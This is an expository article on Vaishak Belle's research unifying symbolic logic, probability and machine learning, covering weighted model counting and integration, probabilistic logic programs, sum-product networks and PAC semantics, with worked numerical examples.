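# Vaishak Belle's research on unifying logic, probability and learning

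## What does Belle want to combine, and why?

Vaishak Belle is a computer scientist at the University of Edinburgh who works on combining symbolic logic with probability and machine learning. His university profile, *Dr Vaishak Belle*, lists him as a Reader in the School of Informatics and, for 40% of his time, Director of Research and Innovation at the Bayes Centre, the university's centre for data science and AI. He was previously at universities in Trento, Aachen, Toronto and Leuven. He finished his doctorate in 2012 and won a Royal Society University Research Fellowship in 2019.

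Belle starts from the claim that an AI system should hold at least part of its knowledge as sentences in a formal language. The sentences carry probabilities where the world is uncertain, and the system learns both the sentences and their probabilities from data as far as possible. Belle expects people to find such a system easier to question and correct than a neural network, whose knowledge is spread across many numerical weights.

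### Smokers and their friends

A small example from Belle illustrates most of the vocabulary. Suppose a system holds two facts, that Anna smokes and that Anna counts Bob as a friend, and one rule, that friends of smokers smoke. These sentences form its *knowledge base*, the set of logical sentences it treats as known. It follows from them that Bob smokes, although nobody told the system so.

Logicians justify that step by going through the possible worlds. A *possible world* is one complete assignment of true or false to every basic statement. The example has three basic statements (Anna smokes, Anna counts Bob as a friend, Bob smokes), so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 worlds. The two facts are both true in only two of these worlds, and the rule excludes the one in which Bob does not smoke. A knowledge base *entails* a sentence if the sentence is true in every world in which the knowledge base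 is true. Here only one such world remains, and Bob smokes in it, so the knowledge base entails that Bob smokes. Without the fact about the friendship, three worlds remain and Bob smokes in only two of them, so the knowledge base no longer entails that he smokes.

All this is still *propositional logic*, which has a fixed list of true-or-false statements joined by and, or, not and if-then. For a hundred people, the rule about friends would need a separate if-then sentence for every ordered pair, ten thousand in all. *First-order logic* also speaks of objects, their properties and their relations, with "for all" and "there exists", and gets by with one line:

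$$\forall x, y:\; Smokes(x) \land Friends(x,y) \rightarrow Smokes(y)$$

The line means that, for all x and y, if x smokes and counts y as a friend, then y smokes. It also covers people whom nobody has listed yet. Russell (2015), in *Unifying Logic and Probability*, illustrates how much space this saves with the rules of chess, which fill about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 in propositional logic.

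### McCarthy's proposal and the main objection to it

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wanted to build whole programs this way. In *Programs with Common Sense* (1959) he described an "advice taker" that would store its knowledge as sentences, deduce consequences from them and act on any conclusion that had the form of a command. He wrote that its behaviour could be improved "merely by making statements to it", and that this would require little or no knowledge of the program. He preferred statements to step-by-step instructions partly because the meaning of statements depends less on their order, which leaves room for afterthoughts. For Belle, the proposal has the further advantage that outsiders can read the system's knowledge.

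The objection is that hardly anything worth knowing is certain. Belle (2017) grants this at length in *Logic meets Probability*, a paper that accompanied an Early Career Spotlight talk at the AI conference IJCAI. Thermometers give wrong readings, smoking may contribute to cancer without making it inevitable, and the person who writes the rules overlooks some causes. The rule about friends is plainly false, and classical logic handles false rules badly. If we add the fact that Bob has never smoked, no possible world makes the whole knowledge base true. The knowledge base then entails every sentence, because no world is left to supply a counterexample.

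A second difficulty is handling data from cameras and microphones. In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue for neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with symbolic representations or reasoning. (Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning.) They consider how a purely logical system would represent a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. One statement per pixel makes 256 statements and 2^256 possible worlds, even without any statements about what the picture shows. (Belle and Marcus give the exponential figure as the number of propositions, but it is the number of worlds.) They conclude that systems built purely on expert knowledge are unlikely to succeed with such data unless they leave the heavy computation to neural networks.

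Probability deals with the first difficulty. It assigns every possible world a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total for the worlds in which it is true. In the example without the friendship, entailment did not determine whether Bob smokes, but if the three surviving worlds are equally likely, he smokes with probability two-thirds. With more than a few dozen statements, there are too many worlds to write down a number for each. In the 1980s Judea Pearl developed the Bayesian network, a graph of the direct influences between variables that lets many small tables replace one enormous one. Algorithms can learn both the graph and the tables from data, so the modeller does not have to know everything in advance.

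### Why probability alone falls short

Belle objects that these networks are propositional, while the world is full of related things. They suit what he calls "flat" data, where each entry is a separate variable. He argues that they suit medical records poorly, because symptoms occur together and run in families, and a table that treats the entries as independent loses those links.

*Statistical relational learning*, the study of how to learn probabilistic models written in terms of objects and relations, developed in response to this complaint. One of its best-known formalisms, the Markov logic network of Matthew Richardson and Pedro Domingos, attaches a weight to a first-order rule so that the rule can have exceptions. Belle gives the smokers rule a weight of 1.2. Each pair of people who conform to the rule multiplies the probability of a world by e^1.2, or about 3.3. Worlds in which Bob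 doesn't smoke are therefore possible but less probable. If Anna and Bob are the only people, and the two facts about Anna hold, Bob smokes with probability 3.3 / (3.3 + 1), or about 77%.

Russell points out a flaw in the repair. Weights fitted to one number of objects do not carry over to another, and irrelevant extra objects can shift a prediction by any amount. Suppose Bob counts ten strangers as friends, none of them counts him as one, and nobody knows whether the strangers smoke. The same weight now gives Bob a probability of smoking of about 4%, because there are ten chances to break the rule if he smokes and none if he doesn't.

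Another family of languages keeps the rules strict and puts the uncertainty in the facts. Belle uses one of these, ProbLog, from Luc De Raedt's group at KU Leuven, in *Logic meets Learning* (2022), a book chapter that extends his earlier survey work. In his program, each person is stressed with probability 0.1 and counts each other person as a friend with probability 0.2. Stressed people always smoke, and so does anyone with a friend who smokes. If Anna and Bob are the only two people, Anna does not smoke if she is unstressed (0.9) and Bob is not both her friend and stressed (1 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.98). She therefore smokes with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.98, or 11.8%.

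Belle's criticism that models are flat fits the graphical models he was discussing in 2017, but it doesn't fit graph neural networks. These pass information along the links between objects, so they can take relational data directly, and Belle and Marcus themselves list them among the advances that widened what neural networks can represent. Against graph neural networks, Belle needs other arguments, mainly about what people can do with knowledge once it is expressed in sentences.

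### What the formal language is for

The 2017 paper states those grounds as properties of formal languages. People can scrutinise the knowledge expressed in them, internally with verification software and externally through dialogue with the system. They can also augment it. For example, someone who learns that Bob has moved away can add a sentence without changing the rest. Finally, they can abstract from it by describing a decision in high-level concepts and omitting detail that makes no difference.

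Abstraction is the least obvious of these. Belle's later survey illustrates it with an example from Steven Holtzen, Todd Millstein and Guy Van den Broeck. A program draws a random number between 0 and 1 but only checks whether it is at most 0.7. Replacing the number throughout with the flip of a coin that lands heads 70% of the time simplifies the program without changing its answers.

Belle also wants the language to do more than encode probability models. He takes seriously McCarthy and Patrick Hayes's 1969 objection that the information needed to assign a probability to every statement is usually missing. In the more general logics that he favours for long-lived agents, a system can hold that one event is more likely than another without assigning a probability to either. It can also represent its own ignorance and reason about how its beliefs would change after an action, such as a robot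 moving towards a wall and taking a noisy sensor reading. Full generality makes inference intractable in many cases, so he describes a spectrum from logical encodings of ordinary probability models to these rich logics of belief, and expects the most useful languages to lie somewhere between. His book *Toward Robots That Reason* (2023) covers the mathematics of the richer logics.

Belle's case that logic supports explainable AI rests on the form of the representation. He offers no experiment in which people understood or corrected a logical system better than another kind, and he says that much remains unknown about how to relate a system's language to that of the person who makes the decision. One of the advantages is also less exclusive to logical systems than it was in 2017, because anyone can now improve a large language model's behaviour by typing instructions to it, much as McCarthy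 hoped. However, a logical system's conclusions must take an added sentence into account, whereas a language model may not follow it.

### Three strands and a misconception

Three years later, Belle's survey *Symbolic Logic meets Machine Learning* (2020) divided the area into three strands. He credited this division to a September 2019 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer-science meetings. The organisers' report, *Logic and Learning (Dagstuhl Seminar 19361)* (Benedikt, Kersting and colleagues, 2020), describes two communities that rarely interacted and often disagreed about the right approach to AI.

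Belle uses "logic versus machine learning" to describe problems that tools from either field can solve. His main example is probabilistic inference. If a Bayesian network is written as a propositional formula with a weight on each basic statement, a program developed from logical satisfiability solvers can compute a probability by adding up the weights of the worlds in which the formula is true. This is called weighted model counting. To find the probability of a query given some evidence, the solver divides the total for the formula with both the evidence and the query by the total for the formula with the evidence alone.

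In "machine learning for logic", the output of learning is a formula. A program given examples of who is whose parent and grandparent might learn the rule that a parent's parent is a grandparent. The third strand, "logic for machine learning", uses logic to constrain or analyse a learner. A constraint might be that an image classifier should never label one animal as both a cat and a dog. Jingyi Xu and colleagues built such constraints into training by adding a penalty that grows as the network assigns less probability to outputs that obey the constraint.

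Belle admits that the divisions overlap. A system may learn its rules from data and then reason with them by weighted model counting, which puts it in two strands. Belle's 2026 summer-school course at the Technical University of Denmark, *Logic meets Learning*, still uses the same three headings, and adds a newer topic, language models that write symbolic structures for an exact solver. This addition matches developments in industry. In *Challenges, Opportunities, and Misconceptions in Neurosymbolic AI*, Marra, Genevès and colleagues (2026) observe that theorem provers, proof checkers and combinatorial solvers are already central to the development of frontier models. A language model that calls a solver is a looser combination than the single language of logic and probability that Belle had in mind in 2017.

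Throughout his research, Belle disputes the belief, which he calls a "sore" point, that logic is for discrete matters and that continuous ones belong to probability and machine learning. He agrees that a formula is a discrete string of symbols but points out that what it describes can be infinite. "The patient has a fever and her pulse is above 100.5" combines a true-or-false statement with a real number, and uncountably many pulse rates satisfy it. The grandparent rule holds for every possible family. Belle had already made this point at the end of the 2017 paper, where he wrote that the possible worlds a logical language describes need not be rigid and discrete, even though the language is. He has returned to such misunderstandings in a position paper, *On the relevance of logic for AI*, and has replied to sceptics of symbolic methods such as the deep-learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and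 Yann LeCun.

Many other researchers also want to combine logic and probability. Haim Gaifman and Nils Nilsson attached probabilities directly to logical sentences. Russell explains that each such assertion only narrows the range of admissible probability distributions, and that it is hard to write enough of them to leave exactly one. His own solution is the open-universe model, which can represent uncertainty even about which objects exist. De Raedt has extended work on probabilistic logic to neural networks, and *Defining neurosymbolic AI* (De Smet and De Raedt, 2025) defines the field as the combination of logic with beliefs. Van den Broeck has worked on "lifted" inference, which treats interchangeable objects as a group instead of one by one.

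Belle differs in his emphasis on infinite and continuous domains, though others study them too. Russell's models also allow unboundedly many objects, but programs usually estimate their probabilities by sampling worlds, which gives approximate answers. Belle looks for conditions under which a finite computation can exactly answer a question about infinitely many things. With Andrea Passerini and Van den Broeck, he extended weighted model counting to real-valued quantities, as weighted model integration. With Brendan Juba, he studied implicit learning, which answers queries from examples without writing down the learned rules, for rules that cover infinitely many objects.

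## How can a logical solver compute and learn probabilities over continuous quantities?

### Counting weighted worlds

Belle's work on continuous quantities builds on weighted model counting (WMC), the adding up of weighted worlds described earlier. (Logicians also call a possible world a model, hence the name.) Every basic statement has one weight for being true and another for being false, and the weight of a world is the product of the weights that apply in it. For a formula Δ and a weight function w,

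$$WMC(\Delta, w) = \sum_{M \models \Delta}\; \prod_{l \in M} w(l)$$

Here M runs over the worlds in which Δ is true, and l over the statements and negated statements that hold in M.

*Tractable Querying and Learning in Hybrid Domains via Sum-Product Networks* (Bueff, Speichert and Belle, 2018) gives an example with two statements, p with weight 0.6 and q with weight 0.3. Their negations have weights 0.4 and 0.7. The formula "p or q" is true in three of the four possible worlds. The world where both are true has weight 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, the world where only p is true has 0.42, and the world where only q is true has 0.12. The formula's weight is the sum of these, 0.72.

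Conditional probabilities are again ratios of two counts. Suppose we learn that "p or q" is true and want to know how probable q now is. The worlds in which q is also true weigh 0.18 + 0.12 = 0.30. Dividing this by 0.72, the weight of all the worlds in which "p or q" is true, gives about 0.42. Because of the division, the weights don't have to add up to 1.

That freedom helps explain why so many kinds of probabilistic model reduce to this task. To encode the weighted rule about smokers, we add a statement that is true exactly when Anna and Bob conform to the rule, and give it weight 3.3 if true and 1 if false. For a Bayesian network, we add one statement per table entry, use the entry as its weight, and add a sentence that makes the statement true exactly when that entry applies.

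Speichert and Belle (2018) explain in *Learning Probabilistic Logic Programs in Continuous Domains* that ProbLog also computes exact answers by translating programs into weighted formulas. For the earlier program about stress and smoking, the solver adds up the probabilities of the worlds in which Anna smokes. Those in which she is stressed contribute 0.1 and the rest contribute 0.018, which gives the same 11.8%.

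*Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains by Weighted Model Integration* (Belle, Passerini and Van den Broeck, 2015) describes WMC as an "assembly language" for probabilistic reasoning. Any improvement to a counting program benefits every formalism that can be translated into WMC, and these programs can reuse decades of engineering on logical satisfiability. The list of such formalisms is still growing, and *Reasoning with Probabilities* (2026) maps part of probabilistic model checking, the automated analysis of systems that behave randomly, to WMC.

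### From sums to integrals

WMC cannot handle a pulse rate, because a sum over uncountably many values would never finish. The 2015 paper's solution, weighted model integration (WMI), allows linear inequalities in the knowledge base and lets a weight be a function, such as x², as well as a number. The computation first replaces each inequality with a fresh true-or-false statement. It then lists the worlds of the resulting propositional formula, written Δ⁻. Finally, for each world, it integrates the product of the weights over the region that the world's inequalities describe:

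$$WMI(\Delta, w) = \sum_{M \models \Delta^-}\; \int_{region(M)}\; \prod_{l \in M} w(l)\; dx$$

Take the formula "0 ≤ x ≤ 10, or q". The inequality has weight x², q has weight 0.3, and both negations have weight 0. With p standing for the inequality, the formula becomes "p or q", which is true in three worlds. Two of them contain a negation and contribute nothing. In the remaining world both statements are true, so the weight is 0.3x², and its integral from 0 to 10 is 100. To find the probability that x lies between 5 and 7, we integrate the same function over that interval, which gives 0.1 × (343 − 125) = 21.8, and divide by 100. The answer is 0.218. (Bueff and colleagues, whose example this is, print 21.8 as the probability because they leave out the division.)

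In the 2015 paper's example, a true-or-false statement p selects between two densities for a quantity x, which again lies between 0 and 10. The weight is 0.1 if p is true and 2x if p is false. These integrate to 1 and 100, for a total of 101. Given that p is false, x is at most 3 with probability 9/100. The probability of p is only 1/101 because the second density was not scaled to integrate to 1, an effect that people writing weights by hand could easily miss.

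Replacing inequalities with plain statements discards the arithmetic that relates them, so a propositional solver can make both "x ≤ 3" and "x ≥ 5" true. No value of x satisfies both, so the integral for such a world is zero and the answer is still correct, but computing it wastes effort. WMI programs therefore use solvers for *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT), which check logic and arithmetic together and reject such worlds. If a problem has no continuous quantities, the integrals disappear and WMI gives the same answer as WMC.

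The weights are usually polynomials, because products of polynomials are also polynomials and a computer can integrate them exactly. A bell curve is not a polynomial, so the modeller approximates it piece by piece. The 2015 paper first uses five constant pieces, then cubic pieces for a closer fit. An "exact" WMI answer is therefore exact for the approximating curve, which may differ from the true one.

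In a demonstration, Belle and colleagues used more than seven million UK government records of motorway journeys in 2012, concentrating on junctions near Heathrow airport. They wrote down a commuter's assumptions, such as that a morning trip through three junctions takes at most 800 seconds. The program then adjusted the weight of each assumption until its probability in the model matched its frequency in the data. The probability of finishing within 1,000 seconds was 45% for a morning trip that took more than 300 seconds at the first junction. It fell to 6% for a Friday on which that junction had taken more than 320 seconds, then rose to 23% after a colleague ahead reported an average speed of at least 95 km/h at the last junction. The paper does not compare these probabilities with actual journey times, so the demonstration shows the range of questions WMI can express.

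### The cost of exact answers

Exact WMC is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of any problem whose solutions are easy to check. Researchers do not expect a method that is fast in every case. Continuous quantities make the problem harder. *Scaling up Hybrid Probabilistic Inference with Logical and Arithmetic Constraints* (Zeng, Morettin and colleagues, 2020) proves that the continuous problem stays #P-hard even if every weight is 1 and no clause mentions more than two variables. It also identifies a class of problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. In this class, the graph linking variables that share a clause is a tree of limited diameter, and the weights come from a well-behaved family such as piecewise polynomials.

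*Numerical Considerations in Weighted Model Counting* (2025) observes that, despite the difficulty of the worst case, many counting programs work well in practice by converting the formula into a form that makes counting easy. This conversion, called *knowledge compilation*, produces a circuit, which is a graph of "and" and "or" gates. The inputs of an "and" gate share no variables, and the inputs of an "or" gate are never true together.

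"p or q" breaks the second restriction, because p and q can both be true. The equivalent formula "p, or else not p and q" satisfies it. A program can replace "or" with addition, "and" with multiplication and each statement with its weight, then calculate 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 without listing any worlds. Compilation may take a long time, but it happens once. Each query then takes a single pass through the circuit, and the weights can change without a new compilation. If no compact circuit exists for a formula, the compiler runs out of memory.

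Anton Fuxjaeger and Belle tried to bring this advantage to WMI in *Scaling up Probabilistic Inference in Linear and Non-Linear Hybrid Domains* (2018). They judged the simple enumeration in the first WMI systems impractical on all but small problems. Their program compiles the propositional version of the knowledge base into a circuit, uses the circuit to list the worlds, and integrates over each world's region. Before compiling, it rewrites every inequality as a bound on one variable, in a fixed order, so that each integral has proper limits. For example, 0 < x + y becomes −y < x. They report that the program performed competitively with the best WMI solver of the time, and it could also handle some non-linear constraints.

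Compilation helps WMI less than WMC because arithmetic constraints link variables. Spallitta, Masina and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing SMT-based Weighted Model Integration by Structure Awareness*, found that even recent WMI compilers produce exponentially large circuits when many variables depend on one another. They return to listing worlds with an SMT solver, but use the structure of the weight function to avoid listing redundant ones. *Hashing-Based Approximate Probabilistic Inference in Hybrid Domains*, by Belle, Van den Broeck and Passerini, covers approximate inference, using randomised methods that split a count into smaller ones and guarantee bounds on the error.

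### Learning a circuit from data

A compiler starts from a formula that somebody has already written. One can also learn a circuit directly from data and restrict its form so that queries are cheap from the start. This gives a *tractable model*, which answers a stated class of queries exactly in time polynomial in its size. The sum-product network is a well-known type, and three rules define it:

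- A simple distribution over one variable is a sum-product network.
- A product of sum-product networks that share no variables is a sum-product network.
- A weighted sum of sum-product networks over the same variables, with positive weights, is a sum-product network.

The network uses products to express independence and sums to express a mixture of groups. Suppose 40% of a clinic's patients have an infection. Of these, 90% have a fever and 80% have a fast pulse, compared with 10% and 20% of the other patients. Within each group, the symptoms are independent. The network is then a weighted sum of two products, and the probability of having both symptoms is 0.4 × 0.72 + 0.6 × 0.02 = 0.30. If the symptoms were independent across all patients, it would be only 0.42 × 0.44, or about 0.18. The mixture therefore captures the symptoms' tendency to occur together, which Belle complained that flat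 models miss.

In 2018 the leaves of most such networks were yes-or-no variables or bell curves. Bueff and colleagues used piecewise polynomials instead and integrated them as in WMI. Their system, LearnWMISPN, cuts the range of each continuous feature into bins of equal width and fits polynomials to the data, choosing their degree with a score that rewards fit and penalises complexity. It then builds the network from the top down. If the variables fall into groups that look independent, it creates a product. Otherwise it clusters similar rows and creates a sum weighted by cluster size. It repeats this on each part until each has one variable left.

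To answer a query such as "weight between 40 and 50", LearnWMISPN integrates the polynomial at the relevant leaf and passes the result up the network. In the paper's example, the polynomial is −0.051 + 0.0016x and the integral is 0.21. This is convenient but limits the range of queries. LearnWMISPN accepts only intervals for single variables, so it cannot compute the probability that x is greater than y, which WMI was designed to express.

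Bueff and colleagues tested LearnWMISPN on 11 standard data sets with mixed types of variable, from medicine, finance and other areas. They compared it with four variants of the mixed sum-product network of Alejandro Molina and colleagues, using the average log-likelihood of unseen data, where higher is better. LearnWMISPN beat all four variants on ten data sets. This count assumes that one baseline score, 17.891 on the Australian credit data, is missing its minus sign, which is almost certainly the case. On the diabetes data, LearnWMISPN scored −6.3 against −15.3 for the best variant. It lost on the iris flower data, with −3.6 against −2.8.

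The size of these margins is hard to interpret. LearnWMISPN mostly used two bins per continuous feature, and it is easier to predict which half of a range a value falls in than to predict the value. The paper does not explain how it put scores for binned and unbinned data on the same scale.

Using more bins can capture more detail, but each bin adds a yes-or-no variable, which makes the network larger and harder to read. For blood glucose in the diabetes data, two bins needed a polynomial of degree 4 and fitted poorly, while five bins fitted better with degree 2. On a data set about clouds, the log-likelihood per variable improved as the number of bins grew. Some of that improvement is automatic, because each value falls in only one bin, so most of the added variables are zeros and easy to predict. Queries were fast with two bins per feature, taking 1.2 to 1.4 microseconds with one condition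 and 3 to 4 microseconds with five.

### Learning rules from continuous data

A sum-product network can be used to answer queries, but it contains no explicit rules. Speichert and Belle wanted to produce a ProbLog program, and their method also divides each attribute's range into pieces. The learner tries between 2 and 40 pieces for each attribute, fits polynomials to them and keeps the best-scoring division. Each piece then becomes a statement with a probability. In one of their examples, "intelligence below 70" has probability 0.12. ProbFOIL, an existing rule learner for discrete data, can then search for rules that connect the pieces.

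They applied this to an artificial university with students, courses and professors, to the World Happiness Report's country scores, and to ten of the standard data sets. One learned rule puts a country in the sixth happiness band if it is in Central and Eastern Europe, scores between 0.079 and 0.104 on absence of corruption, and falls in the third band for health. Given only Slovakia's region, the program calculated a probability of 0.143 that the country was in the sixth happiness band. That figure depends on ProbLog treating separate probabilistic facts as independent, a doubtful assumption for national statistics such as wealth and health.

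Here, too, the bins that described the data best did not give the most readable result. Speichert and Belle compared their standard method with a variant that chooses the bins to suit the rule learner. For the social-support scores, with five bins, the variant produced fewer rules (6.6 on average instead of 8.4) and shorter ones. But on the university data it fitted the distribution of course hours badly, because it did not divide the long courses finely enough. The paper compares only these two methods, with no outside baseline, so it shows that one can learn such programs without assuming bell curves but does not establish how good the programs are.

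Both systems now count as early experiments. Their lasting contribution is the use of a discrete learner for the structure and a separate integrator for the real numbers.

### General definitions and present limits

WMC adds and multiplies weights, but other pairs of operations also give useful answers. Belle and De Raedt developed this observation into *semiring programming*. A semiring is a set of values with two operations that obey the main laws of addition and multiplication. If we replace the sum over the worlds where "p or q" is true with a maximum, the result is 0.42, the weight of the most probable of those worlds. If the weights are truth values and the operations are "or" and "and", the result shows whether the formula is satisfiable. If the weights are costs, adding them within each world and taking the minimum over worlds gives the lowest cost of any solution. Semiring programming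 lets a modeller state satisfiability, inference and optimisation problems in one language. Some of these problems are still harder than others, since finding one satisfying world can take far less work than summing the weights of all of them.

*The DeepLog Neurosymbolic Machine* (Derkinderen, Manhaeve and colleagues, 2025) presents neuro-symbolic AI software with a similar flexibility. A user can replace Boolean logic with fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of truth, without changing the rest of the system. The software's circuits run on graphics processors.

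WMI is now a special case of broader definitions. In *Measure Theoretic Weighted Model Integration*, Miošić and Zuidberg Dos Martires (2021) used measure theory, the general mathematical theory of size, to rewrite WMI's mixture of sums and integrals as a single integral. De Smet and De Raedt's 2025 definition of neuro-symbolic inference is more general. It multiplies a logic function by a belief function and integrates the product over all possible worlds. In the simplest case, the logic function is 1 where a formula is true and 0 elsewhere. The belief function may come from a neural network. The integral is equivalent to WMC when there are finitely many worlds and beliefs are probabilistic, and to WMI when the quantities are real-valued.

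The most developed recent use of WMI is as the last layer of a neural network. Passerini, who introduced WMI with Belle, is a co-author of *A Probabilistic Neuro-symbolic Layer for Algebraic Constraint Satisfaction* (Kurscheidt, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), which uses such a layer to predict where pedestrians, cyclists and cars on the Stanford campus will go next. The researchers marked buildings and other obstacles on aerial images by hand and turned the permitted area into linear inequalities. The network outputs the coefficients of a polynomial density over positions. The layer sets the density to zero in forbidden areas and divides by the WMI integral over the rest, so that it integrates to 1. The program computes this integral once before training, with the coefficients left as symbols, and reuses the result for every example.

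The resulting system never assigned any probability to a forbidden position. A network that output a mixture of bell curves put between 14% and 21% of its probability there, and DeepSeaProbLog, an earlier system that estimates the integral by sampling, put between 36% and 49%. The new layer also fitted the observed paths better than either. Its integrator was faster than LattE, the program that Belle and colleagues had used in 2015, on 263 of 270 benchmark problems. However, the predicted positions are two-dimensional, and the constraints must be linear. Integration takes more computation as the number of dimensions and the complexity of the permitted region increase, and Kurscheidt and colleagues note that no circuit form with the needed properties exists for such constraints.

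Exact methods also fail on large discrete problems. *Where to Approximate in Neurosymbolic Inference?* (2026) considers a task in which a neural network reads the digits in a picture of a 9 × 9 Sudoku and the system must compute the probability that they form a valid board. A computer can easily solve one Sudoku, but this task requires finding the total weight of about 6.67 × 10²¹ valid boards, and no existing exact compiler can produce a usable circuit for the rules.

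The most common approximation is to compute a probability for each rule separately and multiply the results as if the rules were independent. The result can be very inaccurate. If two rules both require p, which has probability 0.6, the method returns 0.36 instead of 0.6. The paper's methods compress the circuits while combining them, which preserves more of the dependence between rules. On tasks in Sudoku, arithmetic and scene understanding, their estimates were orders of magnitude more accurate than those of earlier approximations. The methods also improved learning where the rules were tightly connected, although assuming independence often works well enough for training.

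## Can a machine learn rules about objects it has never seen?

Weighted model counting needs a fixed list of statements, and therefore a fixed list of objects. In *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, Belle (2023) criticises nearly the whole field for this limit. Its languages use the notation of first-order logic, but most of them fix a finite set of objects in advance, so he calls them "essentially propositional". He grants that the notation still shortens models and sometimes speeds up inference. He names BLOG, a language for the open-universe models that Russell favours, as an exception, but its "for all" and "there exists" can range only over finite sets of objects.

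### What a fixed list leaves out

A fixed list of objects can produce conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. Suppose a system is given three facts: somebody counts Bob as a friend, Carol doesn't, and nobody counts themselves as a friend. If Alice, Bob and Carol are the only people, Alice must count Bob as a friend. If there may be other people, this doesn't follow, because the person who counts Bob as a friend could be someone who isn't on the list.

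Probabilities cause a similar difficulty. Most of these languages need enough probabilities to determine a single distribution over the possible worlds, or they fill the gaps with assumptions. Suppose Alice smokes with probability 2/3, and the sentence "if Alice smokes, Bob smokes" is true with probability 4/5. The sentence is false only in worlds where Alice smokes and Bob doesn't, so those worlds have probability 1/5. The worlds where both smoke then have probability 2/3 − 1/5 = 7/15. Alice doesn't smoke in the remaining worlds, which have probability 1/3, and the two given probabilities don't determine how likely Bob is to smoke in them. His overall probability of smoking can therefore be anything from 7/15 to 7/15 + 1/3 = 4/5.

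Belle's paper gives a single answer to this problem, 8/15, which is 2/3 × 4/5. He assumes for simplicity that all worlds have equal weight, but the calculation also treats 4/5 as the probability that Bob smokes given that Alice does, and assumes that Bob never smokes when she doesn't. On those assumptions, the if-then sentence would be true with probability 13/15, not 4/5. Elsewhere in the paper, Belle allows for many distributions. He points out that certainty about "Alice or Carol smokes" does not determine the probability that each woman smokes.

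The logics of belief that he developed with the AI researchers Hector Levesque and Gerhard Lakemeyer are meant for robots that act on such incomplete knowledge. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024), which draws on their work, represents an agent's beliefs as a set of distributions. An agent that is certain only of "p or q" has infinitely many distributions in its set. Such a language has uncountably many worlds, but Belle, Lakemeyer and Levesque showed that probabilities are still well defined if only countably many worlds have a weight above zero. Suppose the robot moving towards a wall in the earlier example considers it equally likely that the wall is two or three metres away, and its sensor distinguishes the two distances correctly 80% of the time. After a reading of two metres, the robot gives that distance a probability of 0.8. If it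 then moves one metre forward, it gives the same probability to the wall being one metre away. A motor that sometimes stops short would spread the probability over more distances. *Reasoning about Discrete and Continuous Noisy Sensors and Effectors in Dynamical Systems* (Belle and Levesque, 2018) covers both sensor and motor errors, and Belle's book *Toward Robots That Reason* adds causal laws, which state what each action changes.

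Belle also criticizes how researchers attach probabilities to rules. "80% of smokers' friends smoke" is a statistic about people, but he observes that researchers often write it as the rule "all friends of smokers smoke" with probability 4/5. This means that in 80% of worlds, every friend of every smoker smokes. If a world has ten such friendships, and each conforms to the rule independently with probability 0.8, all ten conform in only about 11% of worlds. If every world contains at least one smoker with a non-smoking friend, the rule has probability 0, even if the statistic is still 80%. Statistics need a probability over people instead of worlds, and Belle suggests combining both kinds of probability in one language. His criticism only partly applies to Markov logic networks, because their weights act on each pair of people separately.

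### A finite check for infinitely many objects

Full first-order logic would remove these limits, but at a high price. A program can eventually confirm any sentence that a knowledge base entails, but it may run for ever on a sentence that the knowledge base doesn't entail. Belle and Juba (2019), in *Implicitly Learning to Reason in First-Order Logic*, therefore restrict what the knowledge base and the query may contain. (Brendan Juba is a computer scientist at Washington University in St. Louis.)

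Their knowledge bases are finite sets of rules, each of which begins with "for all" and continues with basic statements, or their negations, joined by "or". If-then rules qualify, because "if A then B" means "not A, or B". A rule can be any length, make exceptions for named individuals and use relations among any number of objects. It can't contain "there exists", which excludes sentences like "somebody counts Bob as a friend". Queries must be about named individuals and contain no quantifiers.

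With these restrictions, a finite check can answer a question about an infinite domain, because the knowledge base mentions only finitely many names and treats all other objects alike. A program lists the names in the knowledge base and the query, plus as many arbitrary new names as there are variables in the rule with the most variables. It writes out every rule for the names on this list and adds the negation of the query. If the result is contradictory, the knowledge base entails the query. If some assignment of true and false satisfies the result, the query is not entailed, because the assignment can be extended to the infinite domain by treating every object not on the list as a copy of one of the new ones. Belle had proved this reduction in 2017, using an idea that Levesque published in 1998.

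The paper's example has two rules: everyone is a graduate student or a professor, and everyone except Charles is a graduate student. The query is whether Logan is a graduate student. Each rule has one variable, so the program uses Charles, Logan and one arbitrary extra person, Jean. It applies both rules to all three and adds the assumption that Logan is not a graduate student. This contradicts the second rule, so the answer is yes. If the query were about Charles, there would be no contradiction, because he could be a professor.

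### Rules that are probably true

In that example people wrote all the rules. Rules that a program learns from data will usually have exceptions, so they can't meet the standard of truth in every possible world. In 2000 the computer scientist Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker standard, *PAC semantics*, where PAC stands for "probably approximately correct". Suppose that an unknown distribution D generates the worlds from which the examples come. A formula φ is *(1 − ε)-valid* if

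$$\Pr_{M \sim D}(M \models \varphi) \geq 1 - \varepsilon$$

that is, if it is true in a randomly drawn world M with probability at least 1 − ε. Nobody has to assume that D has a particular shape.

Ordinary deduction still works under this standard, but the errors add up. If "friends of smokers smoke" is 0.98-valid and "Anna smokes and counts Bob as a friend" is 0.97-valid, then "Bob smokes" is at least 0.95-valid. Bob smokes whenever both premises are true, so the conclusion can fail only in worlds where at least one premise fails, and these have a total probability of at most 0.02 + 0.03. Juba (2012), in *Learning implicitly in reasoning in PAC-Semantics*, proved that no better guarantee is possible without more information about D, provided that none of the premises follows from the others. The guarantee therefore weakens as arguments use more premises, and a conclusion that depends on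 50 separate rules, each 0.98-valid, has no guarantee.

PAC semantics also has the problem with statistics, because its probabilities are over worlds. *Query-Driven Learning for Lifted Reasoning* (Ge and Juba, 2026) gives the example of the rule "all squirrels are grey", which is 0.9-valid if at least 90% of worlds contain no squirrel of another colour. If the forest is big enough that every world contains a red squirrel, the rule's validity is 0, however rare red squirrels are.

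### Answering queries without writing down the rules

The obvious way to use examples is to find rules that fit them and then reason from those rules. Belle and Juba point to evidence that finding the rules is intractable in general if they may have exceptions, even in propositional logic. Juba introduced implicit learning in a 2012 paper as a way around this problem.

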